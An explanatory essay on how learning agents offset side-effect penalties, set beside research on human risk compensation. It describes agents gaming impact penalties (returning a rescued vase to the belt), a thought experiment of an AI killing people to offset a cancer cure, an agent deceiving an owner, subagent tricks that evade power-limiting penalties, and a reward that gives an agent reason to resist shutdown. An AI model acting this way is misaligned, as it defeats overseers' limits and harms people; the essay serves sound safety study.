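# Offsetting behaviour under side-effect limits, and what the evidence on risk compensation says about it

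## What offsetting means for learners and for people

Offsetting is a change in behaviour that cancels some or all of the effect of a limit or protection. Economists and road-safety researchers have argued for decades about how much people offset. AI researchers have found similar behaviour in learning agents, which are programs that improve by trial and error. An agent with a limit on how much it may change its surroundings can sometimes stay within the limit by undoing its own work.

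Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small example on a grid of squares. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. It is also penalised for any difference between the current state of the world and what would have happened if it had done nothing, which is that the vase would have broken. So the agent can take the vase off, collect the reward, and then reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Trained agents did this in some of the experiments.

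Drivers wearing seat belts are a possible example of offsetting in people. When the Netherlands made belts compulsory, the death rate fell less than expected, and one suspected reason was that belted drivers drove faster. Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, tested this by having people who did not normally wear a belt drive the same 10 kilometres of freeway twice, once with a belt and once without. Emous (1990), in *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger*, reported Janssen's conclusion that belts make people feel safer and so drive faster and less safely. Other researchers doubt that belts change driving much.

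### Reward, penalty and baseline

A reinforcement learner, the kind of agent in the vase example, observes the state of its surroundings at each step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts how the learner chooses actions so that it collects a larger total reward. The designer specifies the reward but not the steps of the solution, and anything the reward leaves out doesn't count towards the total.

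A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. If the task is to carry a box across a room, and the reward covers only the box and the time taken, the agent has no reason to go around a vase on the shortest path. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide what a designer wants into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the task is why the agent was built, but the other part has to cover whatever might happen in the room.

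The problem also occurs outside toy worlds. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks, and the models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. They did so in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal, and a test that checked only for success would have passed those runs.

One remedy is to penalise particular bad acts. *RLVP* (2026) recommends this for training today's agents, provided a machine can check for the act, as it can for a destructive command. It also warns against penalising unproductive steps, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid them is to do nothing. Training tends to find the easiest way to reduce a penalty, even if the designer intended something else, which is also why the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

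A list of bad acts covers only the harms that somebody thought of. Designers who want broader cover use a side-effect penalty: an amount subtracted from the reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed its surroundings. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The next state is $s_{t+1}$, and the designer compares it with the state $s'_{t+1}$. The function $d$ measures how far apart these two states are, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts.

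To illustrate the effect of $\beta$ with invented numbers, suppose the straight path through the vase earns 10, the detour earns 9, and breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1. If $\beta$ is 3, the straight path is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent takes the detour. Now suppose making an omelette earns 50 and breaking the eggs counts as a deviation of 2. With the same $\beta$, the omelette is worth 50 − 6 = 44, so the agent breaks the eggs, as the cook wants. If $\beta$ is raised to 30, the omelette is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the agent does better by standing still. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also have ruled out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a prohibition.

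Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that every action changes an enormous number of things at the level of atoms, so a useful measure $d$ has to pick out the changes people care about. Several proposals measure lost options, for example by counting the states of the world the agent could still reach.

The remaining choice is the baseline, $s'$, the state used for comparison. The obvious candidate, the starting state, works if only the agent changes the world. But in a sushi restaurant, a customer eating a dish is a departure from the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away.

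A baseline of inaction avoids this by comparing the world with how it would look now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for it. This baseline also leads the agent to put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise version compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened had the agent skipped only that action. The agent then incurs the penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by cancelling it later.

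"Doing nothing" is not always a harmless default. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent whose actions are compared with that crash would, oddly, get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Four kinds of offsetting

Undoing means reversing one's own earlier effect so that the world moves back towards the baseline, as the agent does when it rescues the vase and then returns it to the belt.

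An agent that counterbalances leaves its first effect in place and adds a different, opposite one, so that the measured total looks small. The standard example is a thought experiment in *Low impact*, an article on the website Arbital. An AI is told to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible. It finds the cure, but because a lower death rate would count as a change, it also kills enough people to keep the yearly figure where it was. The cure still works, so the first effect remains even though the death statistics show no difference.

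Risk compensation is taking more risk because a protection has made it less dangerous to do so. In a lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described the theory as the claim that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The idea is older than seat-belt laws. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter in *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, quotes a passage from the late 1930s in which a driver with better brakes soon learns the shorter stopping distance and keeps only the same relative margin as before. Smeed replied to this line of thought in 1949 that he expected some such tendency in nearly every case, but saw no reason why it should exactly cancel the safety gain.

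A recent experiment with face masks supports his view. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), experimenters asked pedestrians in Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a mask and sometimes not. Over more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came closer to a masked stranger, but only by 1 to 4 centimetres. Even if a mask only halved the chance of infection, and people came 15 centimetres closer because of it, they would still be safer than with no mask.

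Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected, and this causal claim needs its own evidence. The Paris team asked pedestrians how likely they thought infection was. Those who thought the mask made it unlikely did come closer, but only about a quarter of the pedestrians answered. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* objects to the term altogether because it builds an unproven explanation into the name of the behaviour. The objection is fair, since a driver may speed up after a safety measure for reasons unrelated to feeling protected.

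In displacement, harm moves from a channel that somebody limits or measures to one that nobody does. Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, found that in counties where the US Clean Air Act restricted air pollution, regulated factories raised their emissions into water by 105%. Air emissions also rose at unregulated plants owned by the same firms.

There is a possible case among learners too. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested whether giving agents a channel for reporting defects would steer them away from reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a trick without doing the task properly. Under the intervention, another kind of shortcut rose from 6.9% to 9.4% of episodes. The rise is small in raw figures and suggests partial displacement at most.

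How much behaviour takes back is a separate matter from how it does so. For traffic measures *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* uses a simple equation:

$$\text{actual safety change} = (1 + f) \times \text{expected safety change}$$

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody altered their behaviour, and $f$ represents the reaction. At $f = 0$, the measure delivers its full expected benefit. At $f = -1$, the reaction cancels that benefit, and below $-1$ the measure does harm. The offset share, the fraction of the expected benefit lost to changed behaviour, is $-f$.

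In one experiment in the chapter, drivers judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. A more powerful engine gave them half a second of extra margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of that margin. The result was worse for painted pedestrian crossings in another study, where cars struck about twice as many pedestrians on painted crossings as on unpainted ones, after adjusting for the number of people crossing. For compulsory seat belts, the chapter puts $f$ between −0.1 and 0.2. A negative value would mean that belts make drivers slightly more careful.

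### Opposite directions, similar structure

The vase and seat belt examples involve opposite changes in incentives. The penalty reduces the agent's reward when it changes the world, so the agent changes the world less, or at least the part that the penalty measures. The belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so the driver can take more risk. Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that safety rules reduced drivers' losses from an accident, and that drivers responded to this reduction.

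Proof that belted drivers speed up would not show that a penalised agent will put the vase back. A closer analogue of the belted driver would be an agent behind a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. Such an agent may lose very little by attempting something reckless, since the filter will usually stop it.

What the cases do have in common is that the intervention acts on one choice and the actor adjusts another. A belt law settles whether the driver buckles up and leaves the speed to the driver. The Clean Air Act bears on the chimney, and the factory still has a drain. In the vase world the designer pays for the rescue, and what happens to the vase afterwards is up to the agent. Peltzman gave the general reason in an interview many years after his paper, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. Regulation stops people from doing what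 they would otherwise want to do, he said, but "it doesn't take the basic incentive away". (He also called his 1975 study of belts primitive, and said it was ridiculous to take him for an opponent of wearing them.)

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Closing the door undoes the agent's earlier action, and we would want the agent to do it. This case differs from the conveyor belt because opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas taking the vase off the belt was the task itself.

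*Test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes a stranger case, in which an agent paints a car pink as instructed and then tricks the owner into not noticing. The trick fails the same test, because the owner noticing is a consequence of the job that nobody wanted to prevent.

Naiff and Goel see little problem with an agent reversing a temporary change soon after making it, but they worry about an agent reversing a change from long ago, because other people may have since made plans that depend on it.

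We therefore have to test whether the evidence about people tells us anything about learners. The shared structure gives a reason to look for offsetting in learners, but learners and people might behave differently. People mostly react to protections they know about. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* predicts almost no reaction to the guard beams inside car doors, since most drivers don't know the beams are there. Once a penalty is part of the reward, though, training can shape a learner's behaviour around it even if the learner has no concept of a penalty. For that reason, learners might offset more reliably than people do. Drivers also have fears and habits unrelated to the rule, and the chapter suggests that fastening a seat belt may itself remind a driver that crashes happen. A penalty in a gridworld has no such second effect unless a designer builds one in.

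## When a penalty rewards undoing

The agent in the vase world puts the vase back on the belt because the penalty adds up over time. In an invented example, the agent gets a reward of 50 when it lifts the vase off the belt, with 15 steps left in the run. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty of 2 per step for it.

If the agent leaves the vase somewhere safe, it pays for all 15 steps and finishes with 50 − 30 = 20. If it puts the vase back after two steps, it pays 4 and finishes with 46. (This treats the penalty as zero from the moment the vase is back on the belt, which is near enough.)

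The agent receives the 50 as soon as the vase leaves the belt and keeps it whatever happens later, so the reward doesn't affect whether it puts the vase back. A reward of 5,000 would leave the gap at 26. A weaker penalty narrows the gap, but at 0.1 per step the agent still scores 49.8 for putting the vase back and 48.5 for leaving it safe. If the penalty rises above 25 per step, even a two-step rescue incurs a penalty larger than the reward, and the agent never touches the vase. So no penalty of any size makes the agent rescue the vase and leave it safe.

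The baseline an agent is measured against can be a world with a broken vase in it. It only represents what happens by default, as Krakovna and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper, and the default can be bad. Its purpose is to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in the side-effects literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging how well the agent performs.

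### Where the comparison starts

The penalty at each step is $\beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$, where $\beta$ is the scale and $d$ is the deviation from the baseline. The three usual baselines differ in when the comparison world splits off from the real one.

The starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, compares the current state with the starting state. The vase is intact at the start, so the agent has a reason to keep it intact. The same baseline also rewards taking the sushi away from the customer, behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

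The inaction baseline is $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, where the 0 means that the agent does nothing from step 0 onward in the comparison world. If the agent causes an effect at step 3, it is penalised at every step until it undoes the effect, even if that takes until step 300.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, the comparison world splits from the real one at the previous step, so the agent is penalised only once for each change. Lifting the vase incurs a penalty of 2. If the agent then stands still, the two worlds are the same and there is no further penalty, which leaves it with 48. Putting the vase back is a new change with another penalty of 2, which lowers the total to 46, so the agent has a small reason not to put it back.

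*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, partly because an agent that does nothing then receives no penalty.

### Delayed effects and the open door

The plain stepwise baseline can fail to penalize delayed damage. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is in the air and still intact, so the penalty is small. By the time it hits the ground, the fall is already under way in the comparison world too, so the vase breaks in both worlds and the penalty never includes the breakage.

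The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the agent's action with one from the state in which it skipped that action. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go of the vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, who introduced the stepwise baseline, compared the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the whole rollout in the 2019 version of their earlier paper, giving less weight to more distant steps:

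$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

$V_x$ is the value of a state by some measure $x$, such as how easily the agent could reach a particular other state from it. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollout values.

Rollouts have a separate problem with actions that only make sense as part of a series. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after take-off, so the agent is penalised for a crash that its next actions would have prevented. The researchers suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

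The stepwise baseline has a harder problem when the agent has to close the front door on its way to the shop to stop the wind from knocking over a vase. In this example, a broken vase counts as a deviation of 5 and nothing else counts.

When the agent opens the door, it immediately receives a penalty of 5, because the rollout from the open door ends with a broken vase and the rollout from the closed door doesn't. The agent is now outside, and the next comparison starts from this state, with the door already open. If the agent walks to the shop, the vase breaks, but it would also have broken had the agent stood still. So the agent receives no further penalty, and its total is 5.

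If the agent closes the door instead, it does not get back the 5 it has already lost. It has already been penalised for the vase breaking, so it has no reason to prevent the break. Closing the door also takes a step, so a learner that discounts later rewards loses a little by reaching the shop later.

Whether closing the door adds to that penalty depends on how $d$ treats improvements. Some measures count only losses relative to the baseline, so saving the vase adds nothing and the total stays at 5. Others use the absolute difference, which counts a gain as much as a loss. The baseline at this point has a broken vase, so keeping it intact adds a deviation of 5, which brings the total to 10 and discourages the agent from closing the door.

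Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent in the comparison world is still at home, with the door shut and the vase intact. The real agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase if it leaves the door open, but not if it closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version of the stepwise baseline in 2019, but for this reason they recommended in 2020 going back to one where the comparison world splits off at the start.

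| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Rescued vase | Door on the way to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the dish away | Agent leaves it safe | Agent closes it |
| Inaction | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent puts it back on the belt | Agent closes it |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the dish alone | Agent leaves it safe | Agent leaves it open |

Every row contains one mistake because the vase and the door call for opposite treatment, even though in both cases the agent reverses something it has just done. Lifting the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a means to an end. That difference depends on what the designer wanted, and changing where the comparison starts doesn't capture it.

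### Letting the reward protect the result

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed using the task reward to specify which effects belong to the task. The designer uses the inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door, and writes the reward so that the agent doesn't benefit from undoing the task itself. The researchers argue that this is a reasonable requirement for a reward. Nobody can list everything the agent should leave alone, but saying which effects belong to the task is part of defining the task.

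In the vase world, the agent would earn a reward on every step the vase is off the belt, instead of a lump sum for lifting it. Suppose the reward is 5 per step and the penalty is still 2 per step. Leaving the vase safe for 15 steps is worth 15 × 3 = 45, and putting it back after two steps is worth 6, so the agent leaves it safe. The reward per step must exceed the penalty per step. If the reward were 1, the agent would lose 1 on every step the vase was safe, so it would not rescue the vase.

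Lindner and colleagues raised three objections a year later. One is that the finished state can have side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent accept them. Suppose the only safe place for the vase blocks a fire exit, which counts as a further deviation of 2 per step. The agent still gets 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 per step, so it leaves the vase in front of the exit. A reward between 2 and 4 per step would get this case right, but to find that range the designer has to know about the fire exit beforehand, and a general penalty was meant to cover things nobody had thought of. The objection is weaker if there is another safe spot for the vase, because using it would reduce the agent's penalty by 2 per step.

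They also point out that many tasks have no finished state to reward. The chemical plant they discuss elsewhere in the paper is a good example. The agent running it earns reward in proportion to the rate of production for as long as the plant runs. The job is never done, so there is no completed result that a reward could protect.

The remaining objection is that the proposal gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown. An agent that earns 3 net on every step loses 30 if somebody switches it off with ten steps to go. Under the old lump-sum reward, an agent that had already rescued the vase had nothing further to earn. I think this objection is the most serious of the three, because the proposal works by rewarding the agent for keeping a result in place, and the reward stops when the agent is switched off.

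The inaction baseline is also harder to apply when chance is involved. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room with a vase, where there is a one in ten chance that a person walks in and knocks the vase over. We want the agent to leave the person alone if they come, and otherwise not to break the vase. A baseline that averages over both possibilities doesn't express this. The comparison has to use the same random outcome as the real world, and they say it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulation.

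Lindner and colleagues concluded that the problem needed a new kind of baseline, and sketched one. The designer draws a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, and marks the goal. The agent may not interfere with anything that follows from the goal, but it may undo anything else. The first vase stays intact because it is off the belt, which is the goal, so the agent must leave it intact. The vase in the house breaks because the door is open, not because the agent reached the shop, so the agent may close the door.

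This rule gives the right answer in both cases, but it requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings and a task with a definite goal. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks like the chemical plant. The rule could also be too strict. If an agent delivers a parcel that turns out to block a wheelchair ramp, the blockage results from achieving the goal, so the rule would stop the agent from clearing it.

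Naiff and Goel consider a compromise based on time. The agent commits to a plan for a fixed window of steps, and the penalty compares the outcome with that of doing nothing over the same window. The agent then gets credit for closing a door it opened recently. Changes from before the window count as part of the baseline, so it has no reason to reverse something that other people have since built on. However, effects that appear after the window closes are not penalised. The window also doesn't help with the vase, because the agent puts it back after two steps, which falls inside any window long enough to cover the door. Naiff and Goel accept this because they think bad undoing over short periods may do little harm.

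A designer could also restart the inaction baseline each time the agent collects a reward. In the vase world, the comparison would then restart with the vase already off the belt, so putting it back would add a deviation. On the shopping trip, the reward comes only at the shop, so the agent would still have a reason to close the door on the way. This works in both examples, as long as rewards are rare and each marks a finished piece of work. In the chemical plant, the reward arrives at every step, so the baseline would restart at every step, just as in the stepwise version.

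### Net change and gross change

Whether an agent benefits from counterbalancing an effect with an opposite one depends on whether the measure counts net or gross change. If an agent breaks one vase and makes another, the number of vases is unchanged, so the net change is 0. The gross change is 2, because it counts each change separately.

In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner proved that attainable utility distance, one way of measuring deviation, is a metric in the mathematical sense. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so net change (the distance from start to end) never exceeds gross change (the sum of the distances along the way). An agent penalised for net change can sometimes reduce its penalty by making a further change, which could only add to a penalty on gross change.

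A metric is also symmetric, meaning that the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. *Worrying about the Vase* quotes Krakovna's early statement of the problem this causes, which is that a symmetric measure penalises the agent as much for preventing a vase from breaking as for breaking one. The agent then breaks the vase it rescued to get back to the default, which she called overcompensation.

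A penalty can depend on net change over time by design. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved in *All’s Well That Ends Well* that the size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe it, the agent pays at each step for the increase in its distance from the baseline:

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}) - d(s_t; s'_t)$$

If we add these up over a run, discounting each step by $\gamma$, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so cancels. The distance at the start is zero, so the sum is $\gamma^T d(s_T; s'_T)$, the discounted distance at the last step $T$.

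In the vase example, with the inaction baseline and no discounting, the agent receives a penalty of 2 when it lifts the vase and no further penalty while the vase stays safe. If it puts the vase back, the 2 is refunded. Leaving the vase safe is worth 48 and putting it back is worth 50, so the agent still does better by undoing, but the advantage has shrunk from 26 to 2. Closing the door earns a refund in the same way, so the penalty rewards both good and bad undoing, though much less than rent does.

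The other kind of netting happens across different things at the same moment. A crude measure that only asks whether the agent could get back to the baseline state has a related fault. It reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase could break a hundred for the same price. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. It goes through every possible state of the world and asks how much harder that state is to reach than it would have been from the baseline:

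$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

$R(s; x)$ is the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. $|S|$ is the number of states. Because of the max, the measure counts only losses. States that have become easier to reach contribute zero, so they can't make up for states that have become harder to reach.

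Their example with two vases shows how relative reachability measures deviation from a baseline. There are four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If both vases are intact in the baseline and the agent breaks the first, two of the four states become unreachable, so the deviation is 1/2. In a second case, a cat would have broken the second vase, but the agent saves it and breaks the first. One vase is broken either way, so a count of broken vases gives a deviation of zero. Relative reachability gives 1/4, because the state with only the second vase broken is reachable from the baseline but not after the agent's actions.

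A measure of how many outcomes the agent can bring about in total would not detect such a swap. Krakovna and colleagues make this criticism of empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its surroundings. If the agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, it may lose control of as many outcomes as it gains, and a penalty on lost empowerment would then not deter it from destroying the vase.

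Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of goals, each written as a reward function $r$, and asks how well the agent could do at each:

$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

Suppose there are two goals, one that needs a vase and one that needs a bowl. The agent smashes the vase and makes a bowl, so its prospects for the first goal drop from 1 to 0 and its prospects for the second rise from 0 to 1. Adding the differences gives 0. Averaging their absolute values gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and counting only losses in the average would give 1/2.

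The choice between absolute and loss-only differences also affects whether the agent has a reason to undo its action. In the simplest version of relative reachability, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty, even under the inaction baseline, because the agent could still put the vase back and let it break. It has lost no options, so it has no penalty to remove by undoing the rescue. If reachability falls with the number of steps needed, the broken-vase state becomes slightly less reachable than under the baseline, so the agent incurs a small penalty and has a reason to put the vase back. With absolute differences, the rescue always incurs a penalty because it gives the agent options that the baseline lacks.

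Keeping separate accounts makes counterbalancing harder, but somebody has to decide what counts as separate. The AI told to cure cancer without changing the world can offset the lives it saves with other deaths because the death rate counts all deaths together. An early proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which Naiff and Goel review, was to describe the world by billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to compare each one with its baseline value. An agent would struggle to cancel its effects on billions of features at once. Naiff and Goel suggest taking the largest deviation as one way to turn these comparisons into a single number. But once the agent has changed one feature a lot, it can change all the others by up to the same amount without increasing the penalty.

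A more detailed description of the world makes the penalty sensitive to chaos. Lindner and colleagues note that in many real environments a small action changes the details of everything that happens later, including the weather. If the measure is detailed enough, any action produces a large deviation, and the agent does best by doing nothing. If the designer lowers $\beta$ until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm, because it treats a hurricane like an ordinary change in the weather.

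A penalty based on totals can also fail when the agent isn't offsetting anything. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the penalty depends on the total mass of waste. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and another produces a smaller amount of something toxic. The agent picks the toxic reaction, and no value of $\beta$ fixes this, because the measure ranks that reaction as the less harmful of the two.

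### Cancelling a gain in power

The attainable utility penalty is also meant to keep an agent from becoming powerful. An agent that can suddenly achieve many different goals has probably gained power, so penalizing changes in what it could achieve should discourage it from doing so. But because the penalty depends on what the agent could do, the agent can offset a gain in power by giving up abilities it has no use for.

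In a 2020 post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a robot that earns a reward for standing on a blue button. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one, while a detour of 46 steps never gets closer than seven. With an illustrative discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 on the red button is worth 0.48 from seven steps away and 0.73 from three. The robot is penalised on the direct route because moving closer to the red button increases its ability to collect that reward.

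Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a while. It incurs one penalty for the ability it has given up, then walks straight to the blue button with no further penalty, since it can't get to the red button from anywhere along the way. Armstrong calls this time-inconsistency, because the robot accepts a penalty to limit its own later choices. People also limit their later choices, usually to avoid something they expect to be tempted by. The robot was never going to go south, and ruling out that move matters only in the calculation of the penalty.

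Armstrong found the same flaw with all three baselines. A ban on self-restriction probably wouldn't remove it because, as he observes in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, an agent can get almost exactly the same result by moving into a position where some of its actions no longer work. One reader of the first post replied that the behaviour is sometimes welcome, since an agent that gains one narrow ability and gives up others may be safer than one that gains power in general.

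A second robot gives the agent much finer control over this kind of cancelling. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Appendix*, describes a corridor lined with teleporters. Any robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. The penalty depends on the robot's ability to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting, so the robot incurs a penalty when it moves towards or away from a teleporter. So far the penalty works as intended, because a strong enough one makes the robot zigzag down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest teleporter all the way.

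Armstrong then adds some spare parts. The robot assembles them into a second robot without ever changing its own distance from a teleporter, so building incurs no penalty. The second robot walks into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button, which earns the first robot its reward. The first robot does nothing for the rest of the run, which the stepwise baseline does not penalise. The penalty is therefore zero, even though there is now a very powerful robot in the corridor.

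Armstrong's longer treatment, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works out how far the trick extends. The second robot, or subagent, has to be outside the first one's control, because otherwise its powers would count as the first robot's own. Under the inaction baseline the trick works less well. The first robot is still penalised if the subagent's actions change what the first robot could achieve, so the subagent has to avoid some actions. But this restriction is weaker than the original one, because the subagent can have powers that the first robot was not allowed to have, as long as it doesn't use them.

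The penalty could include the subagent's abilities, but this requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder can sometimes serve as one. If the agent sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button, it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved with a different goal. In a comment on the corridor post, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and real power the main open challenge in impact measurement.

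Armstrong finds that a subagent lets an agent become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but doesn't let it become weaker than allowed. He concludes that using a subagent undermines attainable utility, which is supposed to limit power, more than relative reachability, which is supposed to preserve options.

Naiff and Goel are less reassured about relative reachability, which measures only the agent's own options. A sufficiently powerful agent can change a great deal and still keep those options open. They add that an agent may not need to build a subagent, because it could persuade a person to act for it. The subagent trick doesn't work against a measure that compares states of the world directly, like the list of billions of features, because such a measure counts a change no matter who or what caused it.

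## Models of how people and optimisers respond to added safety

Two models from the 1970s and 1980s describe how drivers might respond when seat belts or better brakes make driving less dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman assumed that drivers trade some safety for speed and enjoyment, much as they trade leisure for income. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that they aim for a certain level of risk and return to it after any change. Peltzman's model leaves open how much of the added safety drivers will offset, while Wilde's implies that they will offset nearly all of it in the long run.

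### Trading safety for driving intensity

Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the economic idea to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970 and credits Peltzman with thinking it through five years later. Peltzman's driver wants "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and anything else that makes driving quicker or more fun, but more intensity raises the chance of death. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes a later, much broader version of the term that includes driving while tired or drunk and letting small children stand on the front seat.

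A safety device reduces the risk that comes with each unit of intensity, so the driver chooses more intensity. The economist David Henderson, in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, calls this an application of the law of demand, with risk in the place of price. On a family holiday, his daughter wanted to unbuckle her belt to fetch a book from the back of the car. He let her, but slowed from between 65 and 70 miles per hour to 55 while she did it.

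The law of demand doesn't fix how much more intensity the driver buys. An online textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, shows how much depends on the driver's preferences. In its model, intensity equals $S \times p$, where $p$ is the risk of an accident and $S$ is the quality of the safety equipment. The driver's satisfaction is intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident:

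$$S\,p\,(1-p)$$

With $S = 1$, the driver does best at a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to keep its graphs readable. If better equipment raises $S$ to 2, the driver still chooses a risk of 50%, because $S$ multiplies the whole expression and so doesn't change the risk at which it peaks. The driver doubles the intensity to 1, which offsets the improvement completely. An engineer who assumes that the driver carries on as before will expect the risk to fall to 25%.

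Economists split this response into two parts. The substitution effect is that the driver takes more risk to gain intensity, because each gain now adds less risk than before. The income effect is that the driver is better off overall and can have more of everything, including safety. The two effects cancel exactly under the textbook's formula, producing complete offsetting, but with other preferences either could be larger. According to the chapter, only data can settle the size of the offset in practice.

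Peltzman's model predicts that drivers who know about a safety device will drive more intensely because of it. Evidence that they regularly drove no more intensely, or drove more gently, would count against the model, but an offset of 5% would fit it as well as one of 95%. Peltzman found an almost complete offset in American road deaths, a result that others have disputed. In the Peltzman and Strong interview, he maintained that his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response.

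At least one critic, the road-safety researcher Leonard Evans, also rejects the theory. Evans, who wrote *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, finds it hard to picture a drunk driver speeding to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. He also cites a survey in Kuwait one August in which 30% of people in cars were driving around only to enjoy the air conditioning. These examples are evidence against a model in which drivers only want to save time, but weaker evidence against Peltzman's model, in which drivers also want thrills.

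Evans makes a better objection in the same chapter, which is that people seem to respond far more to the chance that something bad will happen than to how bad it would be. A likely $20 fine slows traffic more than a remote possibility of death. A driver who weighed expected harm would value halving the damage from a crash as much as halving the chance of one. If Evans is right, the model will overstate the response to belts and airbags, which only reduce the damage.

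### Steering towards a target level of risk

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk that the population is willing to accept. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature steady, and the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares drivers to a thermostat. Drivers sense how much risk they are running, compare it with the level they accept, and become more or less careful to close the gap. Their combined adjustments produce the year's accidents. After a delay, news of those accidents changes how dangerous the roads seem to the survivors.

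Under the theory, a new safety device can reduce accidents temporarily, until drivers learn how much safer they have become. A slow thermostat similarly lets the temperature vary around its setting without changing the average. If people consistently misjudge the risk, a lasting gap can also remain between the actual risk and the level they accept.

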